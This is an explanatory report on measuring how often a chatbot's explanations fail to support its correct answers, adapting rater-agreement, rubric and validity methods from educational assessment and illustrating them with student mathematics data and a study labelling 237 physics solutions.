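# Rating whether a chatbot's explanation supports its answer: rater agreement methods from educational assessment

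## Answers, explanations and raters: the background

Chatbots built on large language models usually give an explanation along with an answer. Sometimes the answer is correct but the explanation does not establish it. Suppose a user asks for (-8) - (-5), and the chatbot replies that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the two negatives make it -3. The answer is right, but the rule is wrong, because it also gives -3 for (-5) - (-8), where the correct answer is 3. The rule comes from a school student, and Imran and Bulathwela (2026) use it in *The Correct Answer Trap* to show how teaching software that checks only final answers can confirm a misconception it should correct.

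To find out how often a chatbot's explanations support its answers, someone has to read the explanations and judge them, and people who judge written work disagree. Researchers in educational assessment, which studies how to score students' work, have long measured this disagreement. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) traces the effort to an 1888 paper by Edgeworth, who treated examination marks as measurements containing errors. The field's methods carry over to chatbots with few changes, though some work less well when a language model does the marking.

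### Two judgements about one response

Answer correctness is whether the final answer matches the true answer, regardless of the explanation. A marker compares the final answer with an answer key, a reference answer prepared beforehand that is usually, but not always, the true one. An explanation is valid if its stated steps are true and together establish the answer by the standard in the scoring rules. Mathematics examiners already give separate marks for answers and methods. Imran and Bulathwela point out that a student can earn the answer mark for the correct output without earning the method mark for sound reasoning.

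Crossing the two judgements gives four cells. The replies below are all to (-8) - (-5).

| | Valid explanation | Invalid explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | "-3, because subtracting -5 means adding 5, and -8 + 5 = -3" | "-3, because 8 minus 5 is 3 and both numbers are negative" |
| **Wrong answer** | Empty, if "establishes" means "proves" | "-13, because 8 plus 5 is 13 and both numbers are negative" |

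The bottom left cell, where a sound explanation supports a wrong answer, should be empty in arithmetic because true steps cannot prove a false answer. Any response there indicates a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the answer key or the marking. Outside mathematics, responses can belong in this cell without any such mistake. For example, if the standard for a medical question is "the evidence given makes this diagnosis the most likely", a good argument will sometimes lead to the wrong diagnosis.

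Accuracy, the usual score on tests of language models, is the share of answers that match the answer key. It counts correct answers equally whether their explanations are valid or invalid. For example, suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 85 right. Both score 85%, even if all of the first chatbot's correct answers have valid explanations and only 60 of the second's do. The other 25 of the second chatbot's 85 correct answers, or 29%, have invalid explanations, which checking against the key cannot reveal.

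Imran and Bulathwela worked with 20,964 student responses to 15 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each response including a short written explanation. About 60% of the responses had a correct answer and no sign of a misconception, 38% had a wrong answer that reflected one, and 1.6% had a correct answer with flawed reasoning. That last group made up roughly one in every 39 correct answers. Two of the 15 questions produced 71% of these cases, because their numbers happened to let a faulty procedure produce the right answer. A different set of questions would therefore have given a different rate from the same students. These figures do not measure the rate for chatbots.

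### What a chatbot's explanation is

A student's invalid explanation suggests that the student may get similar questions wrong. For example, a student who actually subtracts by the rule above will get (-5) - (-8) wrong. This inference is less reliable for a chatbot, because its explanation may not describe how it got the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail that a model gives with its answer. They do not assume that this detail describes how the model reached the answer.

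A language model produces its output in order, a piece at a time, so an explanation that follows the answer comes too late to have helped produce it. Models do better on logic and mathematics problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write such steps, called a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects evidence against reading the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct reasoning text, and the model still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning followed by a correct solution. In another experiment by the group, replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers on both sides of the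 argument told the magazine that findings like these, especially those from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest commercial models.

Most users never see the full chain of thought, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish it in raw form. A marker usually has the explanation in the reply or a summary of the chain of thought. An explanation is faithful if it reports the process by which the model actually reached its answer. This is separate from whether the explanation is valid, because a model can give a valid argument that played no part in producing its answer, or accurately report a bad method.

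Explanations are worth judging even when the answer is right, because people rely on them. Kim and colleagues gave 308 participants difficult factual questions together with prepared responses from a fictional chatbot. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to go along with the chatbot's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, participants relied on the answer less, but a contradiction is about the easiest flaw to notice. The student's rule for -3 contains no contradiction, and a learner who trusts it will apply it to the next problem.

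### Why examiners use two raters

A rater is whoever scores a piece of work. A classic study published by Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott in 1913 showed how much a score can depend on the rater. They sent one geometry examination paper to mathematics teachers in many high schools and collected the marks. Monroe and Souders (1923), in *The Present Status of Written Examinations and Suggestions for Their Improvement*, report marks from 28 to 92 out of 100. They give the number of teachers as 116, while Brookhart and colleagues give it as 138.

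After running their experiment with two English papers, Starch and Elliott repeated it with a geometry paper, expecting mathematics teachers to agree more closely, but they agreed less. Brookhart and colleagues give the probable error, the distance from the middle within which half of the marks fall, as 7.5 points for the geometry paper and 4.0 and 4.8 for the English papers. Marks for a single geometry answer varied about as widely as marks for the whole paper, so the spread did not come from adding up many small differences.

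The teachers disagreed partly because nobody had told them what to look for. *Are Grades Reliable?*, an article from ASCD, an American educators' association, reports that they were simply told to "grade them". *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that Starch and Elliott suspected some teachers had marked the script down for untidiness while others ignored it. In a later experiment with ten instructors and ten English papers, Starch split the disagreement into parts. According to Brookhart and colleagues, the total probable error was 5.4 points, of which differences in the teachers' general standards accounted for 1.0, differences in the weight they gave to features of the work for 2.1, and inability to distinguish papers of nearly equal merit for 2.2.

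A rubric is meant to reduce the middle figure. It is a written set of rules for turning an explanation into a score, and it fixes in advance what counts and how much. Early evidence suggests that this helps. In a 1924 study that Brookhart and colleagues describe, 55 education students marked one arithmetic paper on several occasions, discussed their results, and then drew up a points scheme for each problem. Their marks varied less afterward, though the scheme may not account for all of the improvement, because they had also seen the paper before. It is harder to write rules that help raters separate work of nearly equal quality. Starch's remedy was a coarser scale, with nine grades and later five in place of a hundred points. A verdict of "valid" or "invalid" is the coarsest such scale. It leaves fewer explanations near a boundary, but a rater who wavers over one of them changes the whole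 verdict rather than a point or two.

Even with a rubric, it is impossible to tell from one rater's scores how much of the result reflects the work and how much reflects the rater. Double rating addresses this problem by having two raters score the same explanation without seeing each other's scores. Keeping the scores hidden takes some care. For *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a study of English and Classical Greek papers from 2004, the researchers removed every mark and annotation from the scripts before assistant examiners received them, because a tick in the margin would have revealed the earlier judgment.

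Examiners who share rules but mark separately can produce closely correlated marks. *On the Reliability of Examination Markings*, a 1922 letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reports a check on the American college entrance examinations of June 1921. Two readers independently marked each of 396 geometry papers, and the correlation between their marks was 0.956, where 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell together perfectly. The readers had the same instructions on credit and standards and had worked side by side for several days under supervision.

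The comparison with 1913 is not quite fair, because Starch and Elliott had many teachers mark one paper, while the entrance board had many papers. Some of those were surely excellent and some dreadful, and almost any two competent readers would rank those alike. A correlation is also unaffected if one reader marks everyone ten points lower. Three of the early studies in Brookhart and colleagues' review found teachers more consistent than their reputation suggested. Monroe and Souders accepted the 1913 figures but thought people drew too much from them, since there was no perfectly accurate measure of achievement to compare the examinations with. Even so, raters without common rules can differ enormously even over mathematics, and finding out whether they do requires a second, separate reading.

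The second reader can also be a model rater, which is a language model used to score explanations. Different papers call it a judge, a grader, an inspector or a monitor. It can follow a rubric and score thousands of explanations in the time a teacher needs for a few dozen. An evaluator has to test whether it adds an independent opinion, and whether it evaluates the argument or only checks the answer.

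### Reliability and measurement validity

*Quantifying marker agreement*, an overview of the field's terms, lists "reliability", "accuracy", "agreement", "consistency" and several more, and warns that writers do not always mean the same thing by them. In this report, "reliability" means how far scores stay the same when the rater, the occasion or the sample of items changes.

The rater, the occasion and the items can all change a score. The 1913 study varied the rater. Brookhart and colleagues cite a 1925 experiment that varied the occasion. In it, 30 English teachers marked five compositions twice, two months apart, and 20% of the compositions went from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Meadows and Billington report the view that the choice of questions is usually the largest source of error in a test, which fits with most of Imran and Bulathwela's cases coming from two of 15 questions.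 A chatbot adds another source of variation, because it may give a different explanation when asked the same question again.

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment, sums this up in a line that Meadows and Billington give as

X = T + E

where X is the score a rater records, T is the "true score" and E is random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in X that comes from T. If recorded scores have a variance of 100 and random error contributes 20 of it, reliability is 0.8.

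The name "true score" is misleading because T can include mistakes. T is what would remain if the random error, E, were removed. A mistake that every rater makes every time is not random, so it becomes part of T and makes the scores look dependable.

A second concept, measurement validity, is therefore needed. It is how far evidence supports the meaning given to a score, and it is separate from whether a particular explanation is valid. Suppose two raters each score ten explanations of (-8) - (-5), all ending in -3. Six of the explanations correctly turn the subtraction into adding 5, and four use the student's invalid rule. Both raters are in a hurry, see that -3 matches the answer key, and pass all ten. They agree on all ten, and would do so again next week. They report that 0% of the correct answers have invalid explanations, when the actual rate is 40%. Their scores measure answer correctness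 well but can't distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones, and agreement is 100% whichever of the two the scores are meant to measure.

Examination boards face milder versions of this. They commonly check markers by mixing in "seed" scripts, to which senior examiners have already given a definitive mark. *Estimation of Inter-Rater Reliability* (2013) compared markers with those definitive marks and found that, on average, they were neither too severe nor too lenient. In the components classed as long, though, some of the variation came from cases where most of the markers disagreed with the definitive mark. Either the majority or the senior examiners were wrong about those scripts, and someone has to reread them to find out which, because a majority can be wrong.

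## Defining the judgement and writing the rubric

A rubric for explanations has to specify whether raters should look for false statements or judge whether the argument supports the answer. This choice matters because several reasonable rubrics give very different rates for the same explanations.

### Four questions about one explanation

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's answer to a question about a violin mute, a small weight fitted to the bridge. Part of the question was whether the last quantity in the list (μ, a₂, f₂), the resonance frequency f₂, goes up or down when the mute is added. The model answered "down" and gave as its reason that the amplitude a₂ decreases. The answer is correct, because the extra mass lowers f₂ as well, but the model's explanation was about the wrong quantity.

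A rater could ask whether the statements in this explanation are true, whether they establish the answer, whether anything essential is missing, and whether the text is clear. If the amplitude does decrease, the explanation is true and clear but gives no reason to believe the answer. The table shows a short form of the explanation alongside three invented alternatives.

| Explanation for "f₂ goes down" | True? | Establishes the answer? | Complete? | Clear? |
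|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mute reduces the amplitude a₂." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "The mute adds mass, and added mass lowers f₂." | Yes | Yes | For a physicist | Yes |
| "The mute adds mass, and added mass lowers f₂. Mutes never affect loudness." | No | Yes | For a physicist | Yes |
| "f₂ being what mass lowers, and the mute being mass, down." | Yes | Yes | For a physicist | No |

Whether an explanation is complete depends on who reads it. A physicist knows why a heavier object vibrates more slowly, but a school pupil may need that step spelled out. No written argument states everything, so a rater who asks "is anything missing?" is asking whether a particular reader could fill the gaps. The rubric should name that reader, for example "a student who has passed the course this question comes from". Otherwise an expert rater will fill a gap without noticing it, and a less expert rater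 will fail the same explanation.

An explanation is valid if its steps are true and establish the answer. How complete it must be depends on the standard for "establish". Clarity is not part of the definition, so the last explanation in the table is valid even though it is hard to read. The explanation about loudness is harder to classify because its argument for the answer is sound but it also contains a false statement, and the definition does not specify whether a stray remark counts as a step.

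### Tests that ask for a reason

Long before chatbots, science teachers used two-tier tests to check students' reasons as well as their answers. In these tests, a student chooses an answer and then chooses a reason for it from a list. Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019) credit the format to Treagust and colleagues in *Informing the uninformed*, where they used it to test 81 second-year biomedical students on the heart and circulation.

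One of Versteeg and colleagues' four questions was whether a red blood cell passes through the lungs' circulation faster than through the rest of the body's. It does, because the lungs' circulation holds less blood. The two circulations are connected in series, so the same flow passes through both, and the time a cell takes is the volume of blood divided by the flow. The reasons students could choose from also included the lower resistance of the lungs' vessels and the lower pressure on the right side of the heart. Both are true, but neither explains the shorter time. The question was designed so that several options could be true, and students had to pick the one that best explained their answer.

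Students' mean score was 3.07 out of 4 when only answers counted, and 1.57 when they also needed the right reason. About 49% of the correct answers came with a wrong reason. This share varied by question, from 36% on the effect of afterload (the resistance the heart pumps against) to 66% on cardiac output and blood pressure.

Part of the fall comes from guessing. A student who knows nothing has a one in two chance on a yes/no answer, but only one in twelve of also picking the right reason from a list of six. Versteeg and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

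corrected score = (score − guess score) / (maximum score − guess score)

On the question about the lungs, 75.6% of answers were right, which becomes (75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 51.2% after correction. For answer and reason together, 29.3% becomes 22.9%. The corrected figures for all four questions add up to about 2.1 for answers alone and 1.3 for answer and reason together, so counting reasons lowers the total by 40% after correction, rather than 49%. The students also rated their confidence, and many of the wrong reasons were not guesses. Confident mistakes made up 10.4% of responses when only answers counted and 28.7% when reasons counted too. The teacher who wrote the questions chose topics where misconceptions are common, so these shares are probably higher than they would be for a random set of physiology questions.

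There are two usual ways to score the pairs. Pair scoring gives one point only if both the answer and the reason are right, as with the 1.57 figure. Separate scoring gives a point for each. Pair scoring gives no credit for lucky answers, but it treats a student who knows the fact but not the reason like one who knows neither. Separate scoring distinguishes these two students until someone adds up the points. In the following example, three invented chatbots each answered 100 questions.

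| Chatbot | Both right | Only the answer right | Both wrong | Separate scoring, out of 200 | Pair scoring, out of 100 | Share of correct answers with an invalid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 60 | 25% |
| B | 70 | 0 | 30 | 140 | 70 | 0% |
| C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 0% |

A and B tie under separate scoring, and A and C tie under pair scoring, though only A ever gives a correct answer with an invalid explanation. An evaluator can't work out the rate in the last column from either total, and has to record both marks for each response and cross-tabulate them.

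Two-tier tests can also be marked by machine, because the test's author has decided in advance which reason is right. A chatbot writes its own reason, which may be one that nobody anticipated, so a rater has to judge it.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a school is deciding whether pupils may use a chatbot for algebra homework without a teacher checking its explanations. Raters score the explanations for 200 correct answers and judge 24 of the explanations (12%) invalid. Basing the decision on those ratings requires several claims, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed setting out as a chain of inferences and testing one by one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to Kane's approach for medical educators, lists four inferences. In the school's case, they would be as follows.

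1. Scoring: the 24 explanations that raters marked invalid really are invalid, and the other 176 are valid.
2. Generalisation: other raters, similar questions and fresh responses from the chatbot would give about 12% as well.
3. Extrapolation: the rate is similar when pupils type in their own homework in their own words.
4. Implications: a rate of 12% is low enough, given what an invalid explanation does to a pupil, to let them use the chatbot alone.

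If any claim in the chain fails, the decision loses its support, so the guide recommends gathering evidence where the assumptions are most doubtful. Agreement between two raters is evidence about the scoring claim and the part of the generalisation claim that concerns raters, but not about whether homework questions resemble test questions or how much harm a bad explanation does. An evaluator with a fixed budget may do better to collect real homework questions than to hire a third rater.

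In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described two general ways for the meaning of a score to go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the "construct", which is whatever the score is supposed to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, it is too broad, and something outside the construct also affects the scores. Messick held that every assessment has both problems, so the practical question is how much of each a rubric allows.

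A rubric that has raters check only whether each statement is true is too narrow, because the violin explanation about amplitude would pass. One that awards points for "quality of explanation" is probably too broad, because raters will give a fluent, well-organised, confident text more points than its argument justifies. Messick called the unwanted part of such a score "excess reliable variance". It can be reliable because two raters who both reward polish will agree closely, as did the two hurried raters who passed every explanation ending in -3.

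Whether clarity belongs in the score depends on the decision the score will inform. Messick gave a similar example from mathematics. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American standards for mathematics teaching treated it as part of a broader "mathematical power". A school choosing a tutor has good reason to care about clarity, but its raters should mark it separately. Otherwise, a sound but muddled explanation could get the same score as a clear but unsound one.

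*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) reports that studies of rater reliability tend to show that rubrics can produce a relatively common interpretation of students' work. It also calls for more rigorous methods and more attention to both validity and reliability. Raters using an analytic rubric score each criterion separately, while raters using a holistic rubric give a single overall score. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) adapted a comparison of the two from Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of rubrics and a later work by Brophy. In that comparison, analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, while holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments that describe a whole population.

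Scoring an explanation on separate criteria takes longer than giving a single holistic verdict, but it lets an evaluator see why two raters disagree, or whether they agree for the wrong reason, which a holistic verdict does not. The extra time is worthwhile even though the chatbot's rate describes many explanations rather than any single one.

### Choosing a scale

The simplest scale is a single verdict of valid or invalid. Raters can learn it quickly, and their verdicts can be reported directly as a rate. However, two raters may mark the same explanation invalid for unrelated reasons, one of which is mistaken, and still count as agreeing.

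Mathematical olympiads mark proofs from 0 to 7, which gives credit for partial progress and separates a proof with a small slip from one with no useful idea. Someone has to choose a pass mark to turn such marks into a rate of invalid explanations. Suppose the explanations for 20 correct answers get twelve 7s, four 6s, two 3s and two 1s. If only a 7 counts as valid, 40% of the explanations are invalid, and if a 6 also counts, 20% are. The longer scale doesn't remove the hard decision, because the rubric has to define the difference between a 6 and a 7 as carefully as it would have to define the difference between valid and invalid.

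Longer scales also give raters more ways to differ. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a language model score 100 chatbot conversations and compared its scores with reference labels. The model matched the label exactly in 87% of cases on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, and in 38 to 58% on four ordered scales for qualities such as helpfulness, where it was usually within one level of the label. This result fits Starch's old remedy of using fewer grades, but it is weak evidence against long scales in general, because there was only one yes/no criterion and it concerned a different quality. Rao and Callison-Burch draw no general ranking from it.

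A third option is to ask the rater to name the first false step. If one rater says step 4 is false and another finds no error, a third person can then check step 4. This works best when the chatbot numbers its steps. It also needs expert raters, and even a rater who correctly judges an explanation faulty may point to the wrong step.

Examiners traditionally give separate marks for the answer and the method. Imran and Bulathwela built a four-category rubric on this distinction, with one category for wrong answers and three for correct ones: clear reasoning, a misconception, and "needs clarification", for an explanation too brief to judge. Without the last category, a marker would have to guess whether a brief explanation reflected clear reasoning or a misconception. When they tested rubrics on a language model, small changes in wording moved its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy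 on each class) by 1 percentage point, and a redesign of the rubric lowered it by 27 points. Removing the mark scheme, which describes the expected method, left the model's detection of misconceptions unchanged but raised the share of sound responses that it wrongly flagged from 18.0% to 25.4%. A list of accepted methods may similarly help human raters avoid failing a sound argument because it is brief.

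The rate of invalid explanations can depend heavily on how brief explanations are counted. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a rater answer "cannot assess", and its user then has to choose how to count those cases. Suppose that of 100 correct answers, 70 have valid explanations, 10 have invalid ones and 20 have explanations too brief to judge. Leaving out the brief ones gives a rate of 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Counting them as invalid gives 30%, and counting them as valid gives 10%.

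There is a reason to count a chatbot's explanation as invalid when it is too brief to establish the answer. A teacher is trying to find out what a student understands, which a short answer leaves open, whereas the rater of a chatbot's explanation is judging the text itself. A separate code for "too brief" is still useful, because a missing reason poses a different risk to users than a false one.

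To measure how often correct answers have invalid explanations, raters need to give at least two separate marks, one for the answer and one for the explanation. If raters also record the number of the first false step, the explanation mark is easier to check. Each further criterion adds rating time, and a small trial can test whether it is useful enough to be worth the time.

### Labelling 237 physics solutions

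Yeadon and colleagues ran such a trial before labelling a set of physics solutions for an experiment on whether model raters check the argument or only the answer. They took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 problems, many of which leading models still fail. They removed questions that needed images, were multiple choice, tested only recall or were defective, which left 79 for the main study. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions with no deliberately planted errors.

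For the trial, the lead author first annotated nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then separately judged 18 other solutions. They recorded whether the final answer was correct, which step contained the first error, how coherent the solution was and what type of error it contained. The figures below are the share of pairwise comparisons in which both annotators gave the same judgement.

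| Judgement | Agreement in the trial |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step has the first error? | 0.434 |
| The same, allowing one step either way | 0.643 |

Raters agreed much more often that something was wrong than on where the problem started. Counting locations up to one step apart as a match increased agreement, but it also makes matches by chance more likely.

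Yeadon and colleagues dropped the other two criteria, coherence and error type, and kept the correctness of the answer and the first false step. On coherence, 92.2% of the 103 judgements were the same value. Two annotators who each picked that value 92% of the time without reading the solutions would agree on about 85% of them, so high agreement on this criterion would have meant little (Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement). Coherence might separate explanations well in a set where some are badly written, but annotators evidently found these three models' solutions about equally coherent. Two categories of error type accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements.

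The largest source of disagreement in the trial was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues therefore decided that abandoning an approach is not an error, but that a false statement made along the way is. For example, the annotator records an error if a model applies conservation of energy incorrectly before moving on, but not if it applies the law correctly and moves on because it doesn't help.

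Their rule for the answer mark counted algebraically equivalent forms as correct, but not matches produced only by heavy rounding, so 0.18 need not match a reference answer of 0.175. They also had to correct the answer key for 14 of the 79 questions. A rater who trusted the original key could have put a sound solution in the wrong group.

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models separately labelled all 237. One model annotated each solution, the other challenged the annotation, and the first then gave a final verdict. The physicists and the models agreed on the answer in 95.6% of the solutions both had labelled, and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time; random choice would give 15.1%. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

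In the final labels, 83 solutions had a wrong answer, 130 were free of errors, and 24 reached the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. The lead author decided the label through adjudication for 16 of those 24 solutions (two thirds), compared with 26 of the other 213 (12%). Errors behind correct answers are the ones an evaluator most wants to count, and the labels for these solutions also depended most heavily on one person's judgement. Yeadon and colleagues add that the labellers had the reference answers at hand, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the answer was right.

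### Errors that do not carry the answer

Yeadon and colleagues recorded the earliest false statement in a solution, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. In their example for annotators, step 2 of a solution says a body fell from a height of 2R, when the problem gives R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The annotator records step 2. The researchers chose this rule because deciding which error caused the answer would need a second, less reliable judgement.

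They then looked at how the 24 errors affected the solutions. In eight solutions, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly corrected it before the conclusion. One model, for instance, gave a matrix's rank as one, calculated a different rank several steps later, and went on from there to the correct result. Seven errors were in side claims. For example, a model asked for a wave's amplitude described its phase wrongly, which did not affect the amplitude. Seven more were numerical or algebraic slips that left the requested result unchanged, such as a wrong factor that appeared in both halves of a calculation and cancelled.

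Only two of the 24 had a substantive failure in the argument supporting the correct answer. One was the violin question, and the other was how many of certain characteristic values of a physical system lie below 14. The model's explanation for the second rested on the false claim that, by symmetry, the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two values in question are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

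Under a rubric that counts any false statement, raters would therefore mark all 24 explanations invalid, although most of them contain an argument that works. To judge more directly whether an explanation supports its answer, the rater instead crosses out each false statement and everything that relies on it, then decides whether what remains establishes the answer. This rule applies to the difficult cases as follows.

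- Repaired errors do not make an explanation invalid if the text replaces the false statement with a true one and nothing in the final argument relies on the old one. A silent change, after which the explanation simply uses a different value, needs more care, because the reader may not know which value to believe.
- Omitted steps do not make it invalid if the reader named in the rubric could supply them. If that reader could not, the explanation fails, even though every statement in it is true.
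- False side claims do not make it invalid, because the argument stands without them. The rater still records them.
- Slips that happen not to change the result do make it invalid when the argument passes through them. The cancelling factor is an example: once the false factor and everything calculated from it are gone, nothing is left to support the answer.

Some examiners would be more lenient about the last of these and treat a harmless slip as a minor flaw in a sound method. The rubric has to settle this beforehand, because the choice changes the rate of invalid explanations. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had correct answers. The table shows how many of those 154 had invalid explanations under three rules, assuming that the slip was a step in the argument in all seven cases of that kind.

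| What makes an explanation invalid | Explanations it counts | Share of 154 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 24 | 15.6% |
| A false statement that the argument relies on | 9 | 5.8% |
| A substantive failure in the argument | 2 | 1.3% |

The highest rate is twelve times the lowest, although both come from the same solutions and the same errors. Two careful evaluators could report 15.6% and 1.3%, and a reader who saw only those percentages would conclude that they had tested very different chatbots. Small counts make all three figures uncertain, and Yeadon and colleagues offer the two substantive failures as illustrations, not as evidence of how common such failures are. The count of eight repaired or exploratory errors also depends heavily on the rubric, since annotators had disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

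None of the three rates includes explanations that are true but insufficient. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted derivation or an unsupported but plausible statement as an error in itself. Some of the 130 solutions without an error may therefore have gaps that a student could not fill, and those solutions would fail under a rubric that specifies the reader. In Messick's terms, counting false statements is too broad a measure of invalid explanations because it includes harmless ones, and too narrow because it leaves out gaps.

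The crossing-out rule requires raters to judge how important an error is, a judgement that Yeadon and colleagues avoided. Raters may agree on this less often than they agree that an error exists. An evaluator can therefore have raters record the first false statement and, as a separate entry, whether the remaining argument establishes the answer. If agreement on the second entry is poor, the first is still usable. Raters should also be free to note more than one fault, because the kinds of failure overlap.

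Keeping both entries also lets readers use the same ratings for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's explanations give good grounds for its answers needs the second entry. A school choosing a tutor may care just as much about the first entry, because a pupil can learn a false side remark as easily as a false step in the reasoning.

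## Choosing the questions and running the double rating

Some questions produce far more correct answers with invalid explanations than others. Imran and Bulathwela found 343 correct student answers with flawed reasoning. Of these, 138 came from (-8) - (-5) and 107 from a question asking for A in A/10 = 9/15. The next highest, 1/2 ÷ 6, produced 19.

The fractions question has the same weakness as the subtraction question. Students also reached the correct value of A, 6, by subtracting 3 from 9 or by cross-multiplying mechanically without understanding proportion. A chatbot's explanation that used cross-multiplication would be valid, because the method is sound whether or not the writer understands it. The equation 2y = 24 has no such shortcut to 12, and only 0.06% of responses to it combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning.

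Imran and Bulathwela also tested whether the type of question affected how often a correct answer came with flawed reasoning. They classed six of the 15 questions as procedural, meaning that a memorised rule could produce the answer. The odds of a correct answer with flawed reasoning were 5.6 times as high on these as on conceptual questions, but the ratio fell to 1.0 without the two worst questions. Fifteen questions are too few to be sure, but the particular numbers in a question seem to matter more than its type.

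Before using a question, an evaluator can therefore list the mistakes that students and chatbots commonly make, work out the answer each would give, and change the numbers if any mistake gives the right answer. For example, reversing the subtraction to (-5) - (-8) exposes the student's rule. Changing the numbers can't help with a question that has only two possible answers, such as whether the violin's resonance frequency goes up or down, because a bad argument has a fair chance of reaching the right answer.

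Users' homework includes sums like (-8) - (-5), so removing every vulnerable question would make the rate look better than it is for them. To estimate the rate users encounter, the evaluator should keep a representative set of questions, mark the vulnerable ones and report them separately. The evaluator can then ask a second version of each vulnerable question, with different numbers, to check whether the chatbot's method still works.

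### Finding enough invalid explanations

If 1.6% of responses are of the wanted kind, a random sample of 500 will contain only about eight. Imran and Bulathwela had this problem with their 500-response test set, so they added all 61 such cases from the data they had held back to test how well language models detect them.

Two small models trained for the task caught fewer than 58% of the 61. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, caught 83.6% and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound responses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 72% to 91%. Two open Llama models caught about as many as Gemini but wrongly flagged 32% and 45% of the sound responses. On 400 faulty competition solutions written by language models, Gemini caught 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right.

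Even Gemini's 6% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when the real cases are rare. Out of 10,000 responses, about 164 would have correct answers but flawed reasoning, and Gemini would detect 137 of them. Applying the 6% to the other 9,836 gives 590 false alarms, or 4.3 for each detection. Those 9,836 include wrong answers, and an evaluator who had already removed them would get fewer than three false alarms per detection.

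Imran and Bulathwela conclude that such a model can't do the screening alone, but it can help choose what people read. About 19% of the responses it flagged would be real cases, compared with 1.6% of all responses. The evaluator can rate more of the flagged explanations, then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its true size. For example, if a chatbot has given 5,000 correct answers and a screening model flags 500 of the explanations, the flagged group would count for 10% of the overall result.

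| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Explanations rated | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Judged invalid | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Answers each rating stands for | 2.5 | 22.5 | |
| Estimated invalid explanations | 150 | 90 | 240 |

The weighted rate is 240 in 5,000, or 4.8%. The unweighted rate is 64 in 400, or 16%, which is higher mostly because the evaluator chose to rate so many flagged explanations. The weighted estimate is right on average even if the screening model is inaccurate, as long as the evaluator picks at random within each group and rates some of the unflagged explanations.

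Oversampling gives the evaluator 64 invalid explanations to study, compared with about 19 from a plain random sample of 400. It improves the estimate of the rate much less. The standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate) falls only from about 1.0 percentage point to 0.9, because 90 of the 240 estimated cases are extrapolated from just four ratings, each of which moves the rate by 0.45 points. Rating 350 flagged explanations and 50 unflagged ones would raise the standard error to about 1.8 points, which is worse than not oversampling.

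When Texas scores school tests by machine, human scorers also mark a random sample and a targeted sample of the responses. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a scoring engine marked about 9.7 million written responses, and human scorers then marked 28% of them. About 10% went to humans at random, and the rest because the engine had low confidence or the response was unusual. The agency judged the engine's overall performance on the random sample, because the engine would look worse than it is on responses picked for being difficult.

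### Choosing and training the raters

A rater needs to know the subject well enough to notice a false step. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, recommends minimum requirements for education, subject knowledge and teaching experience in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). In one of its examples, raters needed a degree but not in the subject, so the training materials included the social studies background they needed. Such materials are less likely to be enough for a rater who has to find an error in a long physics derivation.

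Raters then learn in training how the rubric applies to real responses. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the usual sequence. Teachers and other educators first agree on scores for a set of student responses, called anchors, and discuss their reasons. New scorers study the anchors, practise on further responses with notes explaining each score, and must pass a qualification test before they can score.

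ETS adds that the examples should include unusual responses as well as typical ones. For chatbot explanations, the unusual ones would include explanations with errors that are later corrected, omitted steps, false side claims, or mistakes that cancel each other out. Several examples should have correct answers, because a rater who practises only on wrong answers may learn to look for the wrong answer.

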